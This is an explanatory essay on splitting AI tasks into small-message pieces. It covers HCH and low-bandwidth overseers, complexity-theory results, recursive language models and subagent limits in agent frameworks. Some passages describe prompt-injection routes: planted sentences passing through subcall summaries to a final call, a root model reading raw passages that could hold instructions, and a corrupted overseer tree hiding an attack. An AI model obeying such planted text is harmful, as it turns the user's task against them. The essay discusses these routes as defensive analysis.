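Part of the difficulty is that a privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results with CaMeL. Such descriptions don't help when the right next step depends on what a document says, because the privileged model has to plan for each possibility before the document is opened.

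## What can still be solved when no node reads much?

Some human skills are lost when nobody can see a whole task. Christiano's example, which came from Wei Dai, is translation. Someone who has read many French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new one well, but may not be able to explain how. They can only use the skill by reading the sentence, so they can't turn it into steps for other people to follow.

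Christiano proposed dividing such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. When a group translates a French sentence this way, no translator sees all of it. In "L'avocat est mûr" ("the avocado is ripe"), "avocat" could also mean "lawyer", so a node that sees only this word has to ask another node whether #1, the rest of the sentence, describes a fruit or a person. One extra question is enough here, but conveying the tone of a joke would take many more, and someone would have to think of asking them. Translation skill declines with each round of amplification, because each round trains a model on the work of such a group. Christiano thought the final agent might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

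### Is an impoverished overseer still universal?

Christiano called the person in this scheme an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common queries. Picking out one of a billion queries takes about 30 bits, slightly more than the 27 bits at which he felt fairly safe. He cared about whether this overseer was still universal, meaning that enough copies could form arbitrarily intelligent groups.

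A universal group can still fail at things that one person finds easy. It might work out new physics but be unable to read a French menu. Christiano thought this could be acceptable if the group learned to use outside sources of information well, including human experts. For example, it could hire a translator and weigh the benefits against the risk of an attack.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders argued that small inputs change the project, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that reasoning. A system can summarise a difficult decision for a capable high-bandwidth overseer, who may decide well without any theory of decision-making. A low-bandwidth overseer would need that theory spelled out in steps. Saunders said that understanding this had made him more nervous about whether Christiano's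 approach would work.

Saunders also noted that if high-bandwidth overseers can't divide a task successfully, low-bandwidth overseers can't either. If high-bandwidth overseers can, it may be possible to keep dividing their subtasks until the pieces are small enough for low-bandwidth overseers.

A commenter on Saunders's post suggested using high-bandwidth overseers to design the reasoning procedure for low-bandwidth ones, in case unaided people aren't clever enough. Another objected that a corrupted tree of high-bandwidth overseers could hide an attack in the procedure, and that the attack might then corrupt the people checking it. One answer was that a smaller tree has fewer chances to go wrong, so a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes might produce a good procedure safely even if a tree of 10²⁰ would probably fail.

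### Classifying an image one pixel at a time

Recognising a picture is another skill that people exercise all at once. Christiano nevertheless believed that nodes with tiny inputs could do it, and based this on a game inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows, and the judge can't look at the image. A round might go as follows:

1. One debater says that the image shows a cat, because the animal has pointy ears.
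2. The other disputes the ears. The first replies that two lines, which meet at an angle of 60 degrees, roughly separate the left ear from the background.
3. The other disputes one of the lines, and the first supports it with claims about smaller parts of the image.
4. When the debaters disagree about a single pixel, the judge looks at it.

Christiano had played three rounds and believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images, since nodes can follow the same tree of claims from the pixels up.

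Working upwards takes far more labour than debate. Suppose an image has 1,048,576 pixels and each claim about a region depends on claims about its four quarters. Debaters reach a single pixel in ten steps, because 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Without debaters to choose the disputed branch, a group may have to check every region, which takes about 1.4 million nodes, though each node still reads very little.

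The game works only if people can say what distinguishes one kind of image from another. A commenter on Saunders's post gave the example of two people with similar faces. Their friends can reliably tell them apart in photographs but can't explain how, so an honest debater would have no simpler claim to offer. The nodes could compare measurements of the faces with labelled photographs, but they would need a way to find out which measurements matter. We can't tell from three rounds about easily described images how well that would work.

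### Can such a system compete?

Christiano wanted a system as capable as some known machine-learning method that isn't aligned. If the safe system were much weaker, people would have a reason to use the unsafe one. In a later discussion, another researcher working on amplification thought low-bandwidth overseers were unlikely to be competitive, and preferred to filter out strange inputs before they reached a node. Another participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between high and low bandwidth when he last discussed it.

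Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten questions per node and one day per person could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said that it depended on the person and that most people weren't so optimistic. He assumed pointers, but his guess doesn't settle what low-bandwidth nodes can do, because someone with a whole day can read several chapters of a textbook. An eight-hour day contains 960 half-minutes. If people could divide each day's work into half-minute tasks without any loss, which the doubters question, the tree would grow from about 1.1 billion nodes to about 1.1 trillion.

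### Tiny questions about a very long computation

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need, gives a clearer answer about what is possible in principle. It describes computation with Turing machines. At each step, a Turing machine's head reads and writes one cell of a tape, then moves at most one cell left or right. The machine also has an internal state, such as "carrying a 1", that can change at each step according to fixed rules.

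Suppose the tape is far too long for any node to read. Nodes can still find out how the computation ends if they ask only two kinds of question:

- Where is the head at step t, and what state is the machine in?
- What is in cell c at step t?

To answer the question about the head, a node asks where the head was at step t − 1, then asks what was in that cell. The machine's rules give the new position and state. To answer the question about cell c, a node asks where the head was at step t − 1 and what was in c then. The cell hasn't changed unless the head was on it, in which case the rules determine what the head wrote. Each question leads to questions about the previous step, until the nodes reach step 0 and can read the answer from the original problem.

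For a computation of a trillion steps, the step number takes about 40 bits and the cell number about 41. The tape might contain a trillion symbols, but each node reads only one of them, along with its question and a report on the head. Together these still come to more than 100 bits. To stay below that, designers would have to put the numbers behind pointers and let nodes compare them digit by digit.

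This method needs a huge number of nodes if each question gets a fresh answer, because every node asks two others. Many of the questions are the same, so the system can cache and reuse answers.

| Steps in the computation | Nodes without caching | Different questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 66 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 231 |
| 40 | About 2.2 trillion | 861 |
| t | 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1 | (t + 1)(t + 2) / 2 |

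The method is slow even with caching. A trillion-step computation could involve 5 × 10²³ different questions, while an ordinary computer would need only the trillion steps. The construction shows what nodes can compute using tiny messages when time is unlimited.

### Which problems can HCH reach?

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar construction in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), with cell positions counted from the head. It updated results from an earlier post, in which he compared proposals for training safe AI by the hardest class of problems each could solve. He made these assumptions:

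- The person can reliably solve any problem in P, and nothing harder. P contains the problems that take a computer polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.
- The person can consult the model, and each consultation counts as a single step.
- Training and models can be arbitrarily powerful, and training succeeds perfectly.

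A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for each one, the person has a strategy that would make a perfectly trained model answer correctly. The person need not be able to check the answer. The updated list includes the following results.

| Proposal | Class it can access | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person who has no help | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
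| Debate between two models | PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Imitating weak HCH | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time, given the right evidence |
| Imitating strong HCH | R | All yes-or-no problems that some computer program can always settle |

All of these are lower bounds, so a proposal may be able to do more than its row suggests.

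The improvement for weak HCH came from shorter messages. Hubinger had first placed weak HCH in PSPACE, using a strategy in which each node received the entire tape, carried out one step and passed the new tape on, so the tape had to fit into a question. In the second strategy, a question contains the original problem, the number of a step and sometimes the position of a cell, but not the tape. A 100-bit number can count more than 10³⁰ steps, so messages of polynomial length can refer to any step of an exponentially long computation.

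Hubinger defined strong HCH by its use of pointers rather than by its follow-up questions. He put a Turing machine's tape behind pointers, as in Ought's example, in two chains that run left and right from the head. Nodes then don't have to number the cells, so message length no longer limits the length of the computation.

Repeating the original problem in every question gives nodes more to read. If the problem is about a hundred-page contract, every node has to read the contract. The result therefore applies to nodes with little working memory, but those nodes read little only when the problem statement is short. Pointers could solve this too, if nodes passed on a pointer to the contract and opened only the part they needed.

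One critic argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, so nobody can build the perfectly trained models that these results describe. If so, safety arguments that assume such models would not apply to the ones people train. Hubinger accepted that these arguments don't necessarily carry over, and said researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

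Another commenter treated the complexity classes as analogies. He could solve small examples of a problem thought to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas people have fixed limits. The proofs do rule out one reason to expect short messages to fail. But I think the commenter's reading is more useful, because the proofs replace the person with a program that never misunderstands a question and already knows which algorithm to use.

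### How depth makes up for a small context

Yang and colleagues proved a closely related result for their call-and-return scheme, in which only a child's answer reaches its parent. They limit local space, the length of the text that any one call can see. Depth, the number of suspended parents, can be limited separately.

Let S be the local space, which must be at least as large as the input. The main theorem states that, with unlimited depth, recursive models can solve any problem that takes a Turing machine up to 2ᶜˢ steps, for any constant c, while each call is limited to some fixed multiple of S tokens. The proof shows more exactly that, for a computation of T steps, a call needs room for the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. For a billion steps, log₂ T is about 30. A model that writes all its reasoning in one text may need room for about a billion tokens.

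Limiting the depth greatly reduces what the system can solve.

| Depth | What the model can solve with local space S |
|---|---|
| No calls | Everything that takes about S steps, and nothing that takes much more than S² |
| A fixed number of levels | Everything that needs about S cells of memory |
| Unlimited | Everything that takes up to 2ᶜˢ steps |

The suspended parents act as the system's memory. If there are at most three levels and each call holds 1,000 tokens, the system never stores more than 3,000 tokens. With a million levels it can store a billion, though no call holds more than 1,000 of them. A system with a fixed number of levels is therefore no more powerful than a single model that regularly summarises its own work and deletes the original.

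Yang and colleagues also proved that more elaborate systems, with several models, tools and any fixed rules for combining them, can't exceed these limits unless the tools themselves do the extra computation. Part of the reason is that if each call holds at most L symbols, the number of possible calls is at most exponential in L, so a program could in principle list them all and work out their answers.

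The same count shows why low-bandwidth overseers need pointers. If a system accepts only 10⁸ different questions and always gives each one the same answer, its entire behaviour fits in a table of 10⁸ answers, however many nodes it uses. With pointers, the visible words "Summarize the book #1" can refer to any book, so the same short question can have a different correct answer for each book.

### Do trained models gain from seeing less?

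Yang and colleagues tested recursive models on two kinds of search. The first was SAT, in which a model has to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to try one value at a time. Each child examined what remained of the problem and returned "Yes" or "No". On 100 new problems at each level, where guessing would get 50%, the model answered 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones correctly.

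The model scored 64% on hard puzzles without training on any, which suggests that it learned something about how to search. But the larger models it was compared with, such as GPT-4o at 48.8%, received only ordinary prompts and no training on these searches, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from recursion.

The second test, on a 4 × 4 version of the board game Go, was better controlled. Yang and colleagues trained three small models of the same size on the same exact searches. One wrote out all its reasoning in a single text. Another, called PENCIL, also used one text but could erase its working and keep summaries. The third, the recursive model, gave each board position to a separate call, which returned only "Win" or "Lose".

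| Result | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the whole search | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Reproduced searches longer than those in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Gave the correct answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

This is a working example of nodes that read very little. Each of the 16 points on the Go board is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3¹⁶ arrangements, or about 86 million positions once we include whose turn it is. That is below Christiano's 10⁸, if a node needs no record of earlier moves. Each reply is one bit. Go suits such replies unusually well, because a player can tell whether a move wins just from whether it leaves the opponent in a losing position.

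*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* examines a possible benefit of isolation other than saving space. Models learned to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model read the full record of the calculation, while a recursive model read only the part for the current subproblem. Both trained on the same calculations.

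When the test problems resembled the training problems, the two models did about equally well once they had enough examples. The paper's theory predicts this, because a model that sees everything can learn to ignore what it doesn't need with little extra training. The results were very different on longer calculations. The training records contained up to 595 tokens.

| Length compared with the training limit | Full record | Current subproblem only |
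|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The model with the full record ended up doing no better than guessing among the ten possible digits. The recursive model could still solve most long calculations because they consisted of familiar subproblems. Its accuracy fell in the last row, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

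Further tests showed that the model with the full record had learned shortcuts instead. In one test, a number deep inside each training calculation happened to equal the final answer. When the two no longer matched, this model still gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which couldn't see the number when it gave its answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such tests, the recursive model's accuracy ranged from 86.0% to 99.7%, and the other model's from 0.3% to 14.7%.

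So reading less can make a model more reliable when irrelevant text contains misleading patterns. But the models were small, and the training data showed them how to divide every problem. Neither paper tests whether a model can find a good way to divide a task on its own.

### What does a short reply leave out?

A one-bit reply works when the parent knows exactly what to ask, but short replies work much less well when a child has to summarise something before anyone knows which details will matter. Suppose a document answers 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a child may send back only 20 bits. It could record 20 of the answers and leave the parent to guess the other 80, which would give 60 correct answers on average. A code that spreads its errors across all 100 answers could do better, but information theory shows that no code can average more than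 about 76 correct.

If the parent first says which question it cares about, one bit is enough to answer it perfectly. A system with small messages therefore does better by asking specific questions than by requesting a general summary. A pointer to the document also helps, because the parent can return to the document when a new question comes up.

The SAT experiment shows that questions can also be too short. Yang and colleagues gave every call the full original puzzle so each child could see the overall goal. They also kept the wording of each subquestion in the parent's text so the parent would know what the answer referred to. Neither the SAT nor the Go experiment varied the length of replies, so the scores don't show how quickly accuracy falls as messages shrink.

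Short replies also make mistakes harder to notice. A tree with three levels below the top, where each parent has ten children, has 1,111 nodes. If each node is right 99.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 33%. Some mistakes won't affect the final answer, but if a child replies only "Lose", nothing in the reply helps the parent spot a mistake that does.

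Yang and colleagues point out that errors can also accumulate in one long text, and that discarding a child's reasoning stops its mistakes from confusing other calls. But discarding the reasoning also removes the evidence that could have exposed a wrong answer. In Patchwork, a participant who doubted a short reply could still open the workspace behind it.

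## What do recursive language models cap, and what do they leave open?

A recursive language model (RLM) divides a long task by writing its own programs, which call other models. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab introduced the method in *Recursive Language Models*. The method gives the model something close to a pointer to its input and shortens the printed text the model sees, but most other channels have no special limit.

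The method places an ordinary language model in a REPL (short for "read-eval-print loop"), a programming session that runs each piece of code it receives and remembers the variables. The model that handles the user's request is called the root. An RLM works as follows:

1. The software stores the user's prompt in a variable and adds a function for calling a model.
2. It gives the root a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access parts of it.
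3. The root writes code, which can search the prompt, cut it up or call a model on any piece of it.
4. The REPL runs the code and keeps the results in variables.
5. The software adds the code, and a shortened version of whatever it printed, to the root's text.
6. The root keeps writing code until it sets a variable called `Final`, whose contents go to the user.

Zhang and colleagues call the variable that holds the prompt a "symbolic handle". In their experiments, the root reads the full question directly and uses the handle only for the documents.

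Many agents can also run code and call other models, but they have to write out each call. An RLM can put the call inside a loop, so two lines of code can send a thousand passages to a thousand subcalls. It can also return a variable as its answer, which may be far longer than anything the root could write.

### One question about 1,000 documents

In one run, GPT-5 had to use 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, to name the winner of a beauty pageant. The question was about 140 words long and didn't name the event. It described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who won the pageant in the festival's thirteenth year.

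The root's first program searched every document for nine terms, including "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew), "Agoo" (a town) and "beauty pageant". For each term, it printed up to five passages, with 400 characters on either side of the match. One passage looked promising, so the root sent it to a subcall, which replied that the winner was probably Maria Dalmacio. The program stored this reply in the variable `answer6` and printed it.

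The root then made two more subcalls to check. One received the full article, returned the year, the name of the pageant and the winner's full name, and confirmed that this was the thirteenth festival. The other received only that line and returned the winner's first and last names. The answer was correct, and the whole run cost about 8 cents.

| Reader | What it read | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | All the documents | 8.3 million tokens |
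| Root | The question, the printed passages and three short replies | At most about 36,000 characters of passages |
| First subcall | The promising passage and a question | Not reported |
| Second subcall | The article and a question | About 8,300 tokens, if the article was of average length |
| Third subcall | One line of details and an instruction | 57 characters of details |

The root's 36,000 characters are about 9,000 tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the collection, and truncation may have reduced this. Ordinary code did nearly all the reading, which takes little compute, but this worked here only because GPT-5 guessed which words to search for.

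### Can the root read the whole prompt anyway?

Zhang and colleagues truncate printed output to keep it from filling the root's context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Models tend to do worse as the window fills. Truncation also forces the root to handle long texts through variables and subcalls.

If each turn adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the root can take at most K/c turns. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so a limit of 2,000 tokens per turn would allow 136 turns, each with any number of subcalls. The 2,000 tokens would have to cover the root's code as well as the output, because the software keeps both. Zhang and colleagues don't consider K/c a fundamental limit, because the root's own history could also be moved into a variable.

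K also limits the root's total intake, whatever the value of c, as long as the history stays in the window. At the 17.6 bits per token used earlier, GPT-5's window can hold about 4.8 million bits, while Christiano felt quite unsafe with 100 bits.

Within that limit, the root can print the prompt piece by piece and read all of it. *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* describes a version built by Prime Intellect, an AI company, in which the root sees at most 8,192 characters of output per turn by default. One task that Zhang and colleagues tested had a prompt of 76,803 characters, so a root with this cap could read it all in ten turns. The pageant documents would not fit in GPT-5's window, because they would fill it 30 times over.

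A limit on turns would tighten the bound. In one training experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped the root after 20 turns. Combined with Prime Intellect's cap, this would let the root see at most 163,840 characters of output, which is still the length of a short book.

### Which channels have a limit?

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Printed output in one turn | A fixed cap |
| Printed output over the whole run | The root's context window |
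| Text given to a subcall | The called model's context window |
| A subcall's answer | The most the called model can write |
| Values kept in variables | The computer's memory |
| Number of subcalls | None in the basic design |

The instructions that Zhang and colleagues give the root encourage large subcalls, for example by suggesting that it give a called model ten documents at a time. But Qwen3-Coder made thousands of subcalls for basic tasks, so the researchers added a warning to aim for about 200,000 characters per call.

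In one run, Qwen3-Coder had to classify 3,182 short questions by topic, and it wrote a function that used a separate subcall for each one. Each subcall read about as little as a useful node can. GPT-5 typically used around ten calls for a task like this. An RLM can therefore give its subcalls narrow inputs, but doing so costs more to run, and nothing in the design favours it.

Text can also pass from one subcall to another without the root reading it. In one example from the instructions, subcalls summarise each section of a document, and the program hands all the summaries to a final subcall, which answers the question. If someone planted a malicious sentence in one section, the sentence could reach the final subcall through that section's summary. This is much like the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents.

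The root is exposed too. In the pageant run, it read raw passages from the documents and then wrote more code, so an instruction planted near the words "beauty pageant" might have reached it. CaMeL avoids this by having its planner finish the program before any model reads the data. Zhang and colleagues say the best ways to build guardrails for RLMs remain "highly underexplored".

Prime Intellect lets only subcalls use tools such as web search, because tools can produce a lot of text. A single web page can add tens of thousands of tokens. This keeps the root's context window clear, but it reverses Willison's pattern for protecting assistants, in which the model that reads untrusted text has no tools.

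### Is a variable the same as a pointer in HCH?

For the root, a variable does most of what a pointer does. The root can pass `context` to a function, store a reply in `answer6` and return a result, all without reading any of them.

The similarity to Ought's design ends when the root calls another model. If the root includes a variable in a subcall's prompt, the program replaces the variable with its contents before the called model sees the prompt. In Ought's design, the next node would see the pointer #1 and could decide whether to open it. In the standard RLM, a called model has no REPL, so it can't use pointers or make calls of its own and has to answer from the text it receives.

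Deeper RLMs come closer to HCH. They add a function, `rlm_query(context, query)`, which starts a child with its own REPL and the data stored in a variable. The child can divide the data further. At the maximum depth, the function makes an ordinary model call instead.

Variables can also change, whereas HCH pointers always lead to the same data. Code could overwrite `context` halfway through a run, and later code would then read different data. Prime Intellect uses this to let the root revise its answer in a variable many times before marking it as ready.

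Code can also act on text that no model has read. For example, a program can call a model only if the word "refund" appears in a document. In Ought's design, someone would have to open the pointer to check for the word. The code is faster, but whoever wrote the document can influence what the program does, even if the root never prints any of it.

A model may also fail to use its pointers. In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to list every pair of users who had asked certain kinds of questions. It sent the questions to subcalls in batches, found 131 matching users and stored all 8,515 pairs in a variable. It then repeated much of the work five times and wrote out a wrong answer itself instead of returning the stored list.

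### How much do subcalls help?

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the pageant. OOLONG requires a model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and compare the totals. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to list all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

They also varied the recursion depth. At depth 0, the root has a REPL but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can call other RLMs. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on OOLONG-Pairs, where they also reflect partly correct lists.

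| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
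| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the REPL accounts for most of GPT-5's improvement. GPT-5 alone scores zero because the documents don't fit into its context window, but it scores 88% once it can search them with code. Subcalls add only about 3 points there, compared with 20 on OOLONG, where a model has to read the entries because a program can't classify them by keyword.

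A system can use a handle to the documents without being an RLM. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5 when it had the documents in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, it scored 4.8%, compared with 58.0% for the RLM at depth 1. OOLONG-Pairs has just 20 questions, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) argues that recursion helps only marginally. With Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, it reports 53.8% without subcalls and 59.8% with them. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, 66.0% without and 56.0% with, so it isn't clear that subcalls help on this benchmark. Neither result is much evidence about whether they help on OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every entry.

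An RLM's performance depends heavily on how well the root divides the work. Zhang and colleagues also tried LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of connected steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as an RLM. In mathematics, however, it scored 26.0% alone and only 5.6% as an RLM.

They then added detailed hints on how to divide the problems. They told the root to copy each subquestion exactly, include any earlier results it needed, ask for only the final value, and check every answer before using it, for example with a second subcall. The overall score rose to 65.6%, and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Without a REPL, the same general advice lowered GPT-5.2's overall score to 28.6%. Short replies and separate subquestions can therefore work well, but here people had to explain how to use them.

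### Does more depth help?

GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs with each extra level of recursion, while Qwen3-Coder got worse on several tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to programming mistakes. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that won't run, and in a deeper RLM its subcalls can make the same mistakes.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested depth with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase hidden in unrelated text, and the other was OOLONG.

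| Task and model | No RLM | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Hidden phrase, Kimi K2 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek's average time on the hidden-phrase task rose from 3.6 seconds without an RLM to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one case, it had to find "magic numbers" that were in the prompt, but it answered from memory with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

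Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 examples. DeepSeek's improvement on OOLONG is also misleading. According to Wang's notes on an early run, the model had found the answers without an RLM but scored zero because it wrote long explanations in the wrong format. The results are better evidence that RLMs can harm performance on tasks a model already does well.

Extra depth may not be necessary in principle. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* uses only depth 1, which it describes as just as expressive as deeper recursion. Yang and colleagues' proof that shallow recursion adds little power doesn't settle whether RLMs need more depth, because an RLM's variables give it a large memory outside any model's context window.

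### Can training or fixed programs do better?

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 examples of a larger model working as an RLM. They trained it only to act as the root, since answering a subcall is much like answering any other question. The small model's scores on the four benchmarks rose by a median of 28.3%, and it ran more than three times as fast.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* reports that RLMs trained on short tasks can handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The explanation is that each call still receives a familiar amount and kind of text, even when the whole task is new. In another experiment, training with simulated subcalls produced RLM-27B, which did 26.9% better on average than the untrained model in the same RLM setup and used about half as many tokens.

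The paper also tested a version with neither subcalls nor truncation. It did well when code alone could solve a task but struggled when models had to read many passages for their meaning. Since this version lacked both features, the comparison can't show how much truncation contributed.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't let the model write the program. In its system, λ-RLM, a planner decides in advance how to combine a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, filtering a list and joining results. The language model reads only the smallest pieces, which always fit into its context window.

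Suppose a text has n tokens, each split produces k parts, and splitting stops when a part has at most τ tokens. The number of levels is then logₖ(n/τ), rounded up. With a million tokens, ten parts per split and a threshold of 10,000 tokens, the system needs two levels and 100 calls on the smallest parts. Lowering the threshold to 100 tokens raises this to four levels and 10,000 calls.

λ-RLM beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, and cut the time by up to a factor of 4.1. Roy and colleagues wanted predictable costs and better accuracy, not protection from attacks. But their threshold limits how much of the document each model call can read, which the cap on printed output does not do. The price is flexibility, because a fixed plan can't follow up an unexpected clue as GPT-5 did in its search for the pageant winner.

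## Do today's agent frameworks limit what passes between agents?

Current agent frameworks usually encourage short reports but don't enforce a maximum length. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop until it finishes a task. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. Most frameworks cap how many subagents can run at once, and some cap how deeply they can nest. These caps help control cost, but they don't limit what one agent can learn, because agents can also share files and often message each other directly.

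### What does the parent send, and what comes back?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report their findings. The lead agent then writes the answer or starts more subagents.

At first the lead agent sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents often misunderstood these or repeated each other's searches. In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A node in plain HCH has the same difficulty, since it knows only what is in its question.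 A tight limit on the length of questions would have made the problem worse.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives its subagents more than a question. According to Anthropic, the main agent writes a message describing the task, and an ordinary subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation. But most subagents also load the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of its code, and they can open files themselves. Anthropic says that only a subagent's final message returns to the parent, while the files it read and the results of its tool calls stay in its own context window.

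Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation, even if that is 150,000 tokens long. Only the fork's final result comes back, so it usually receives much more than it returns.

Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and planning changes resemble the nodes of weak HCH because they answer once and cannot take follow-up questions. The main agent can resume most other subagents, as in strong HCH, and they keep a full history of what they read and did.

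Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also collects reports from subagents and combines them. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental mode for large batches of similar tasks. The user supplies a table. Codex starts one worker for each row and inserts that row's values into a standard instruction. For example, a worker might receive the name and owner of a software component and an instruction to review it. Each worker must report exactly once.

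OpenAI also offers a multi-agent feature to developers who build their own applications. A root agent can create subagents, which can create more subagents, and OpenAI gives all of them the same tools.

### Which limits apply?

The table gives default values from May 2026 for Codex and from late 2026 for Claude Code and OpenAI's multi-agent feature.

| System | Parent sends | Child returns | Limit on a report's length | Limits on agents | Longer output |
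|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system (2025) | Objective, output format, guidance and boundaries | Findings | Advice only | Advice only | Subagent can store it and return a reference |
| Claude Code subagents | Task message (a fork also gets the whole conversation) | Final report | Advice only | 20 at once, three layers deep | Fills the parent's context window |
| Claude Code agent teams | Task message | Final answer, plus messages at any time | None given | No fixed number, one layer of teammates | Unclear |
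| Codex subagents | Task, or one row of a table | Report, or an object with fixed fields | Advice only, with an optional format for table jobs | Six at once, one layer deep | Fills the main agent's context window, or goes into a file for table jobs |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | Task and later messages | Results and messages | Unclear | Three active at once, any depth | Unclear |

Limits on how many agents run at once or how deeply they nest don't restrict the length of any report. Claude Code lets up to 20 subagents run at once but doesn't limit the total in a session, so a main agent could receive 1,000 reports. By default, Codex lets the main agent start subagents but doesn't let those subagents start their own. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can multiply the number of agents, which uses more tokens and takes longer.

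Developers mostly put advice about length in prompts. OpenAI recommends that subagents return summaries instead of raw output, and in its newer guidance for Codex it tells users to specify the kind of summary they want. Anthropic also puts rules about effort in its research system's prompts. A simple factual question should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Anthropic added these rules because early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 subagents for a simple question. The rules help, but a model can fail to follow them.

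Even a numeric limit may be only advisory. Claude Code's main agent reads a short description of each available subagent, and Anthropic advises users to keep these brief. If the descriptions together exceed 15,000 tokens, Claude Code shows a warning but still loads every subagent.

The model's output limit and the parent's context window cap the length of a single report, but a report of six tokens can already carry more than the 100 bits at which Christiano felt quite unsafe.

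### Firmer limits on tool output

Claude Code has stricter rules for program output than for reports from agents. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a setting that keeps 32,000 characters of a background task's output by default, and at most 160,000. The entry refers to background commands, and doesn't make clear whether the setting also covers subagents' reports.

Truncating an output can remove its most important part. If a program runs 5,000 tests and prints the failures at the end, someone who sees only the first 30,000 characters may think every test passed. AIWG's *Disk-Based Output Patterns*, a guide from a project that builds on Claude Code, says that Claude Code used to cut large tool outputs at 30,000 characters. Since version 2.1.2, it has saved the full output to disk and returned the file's path.

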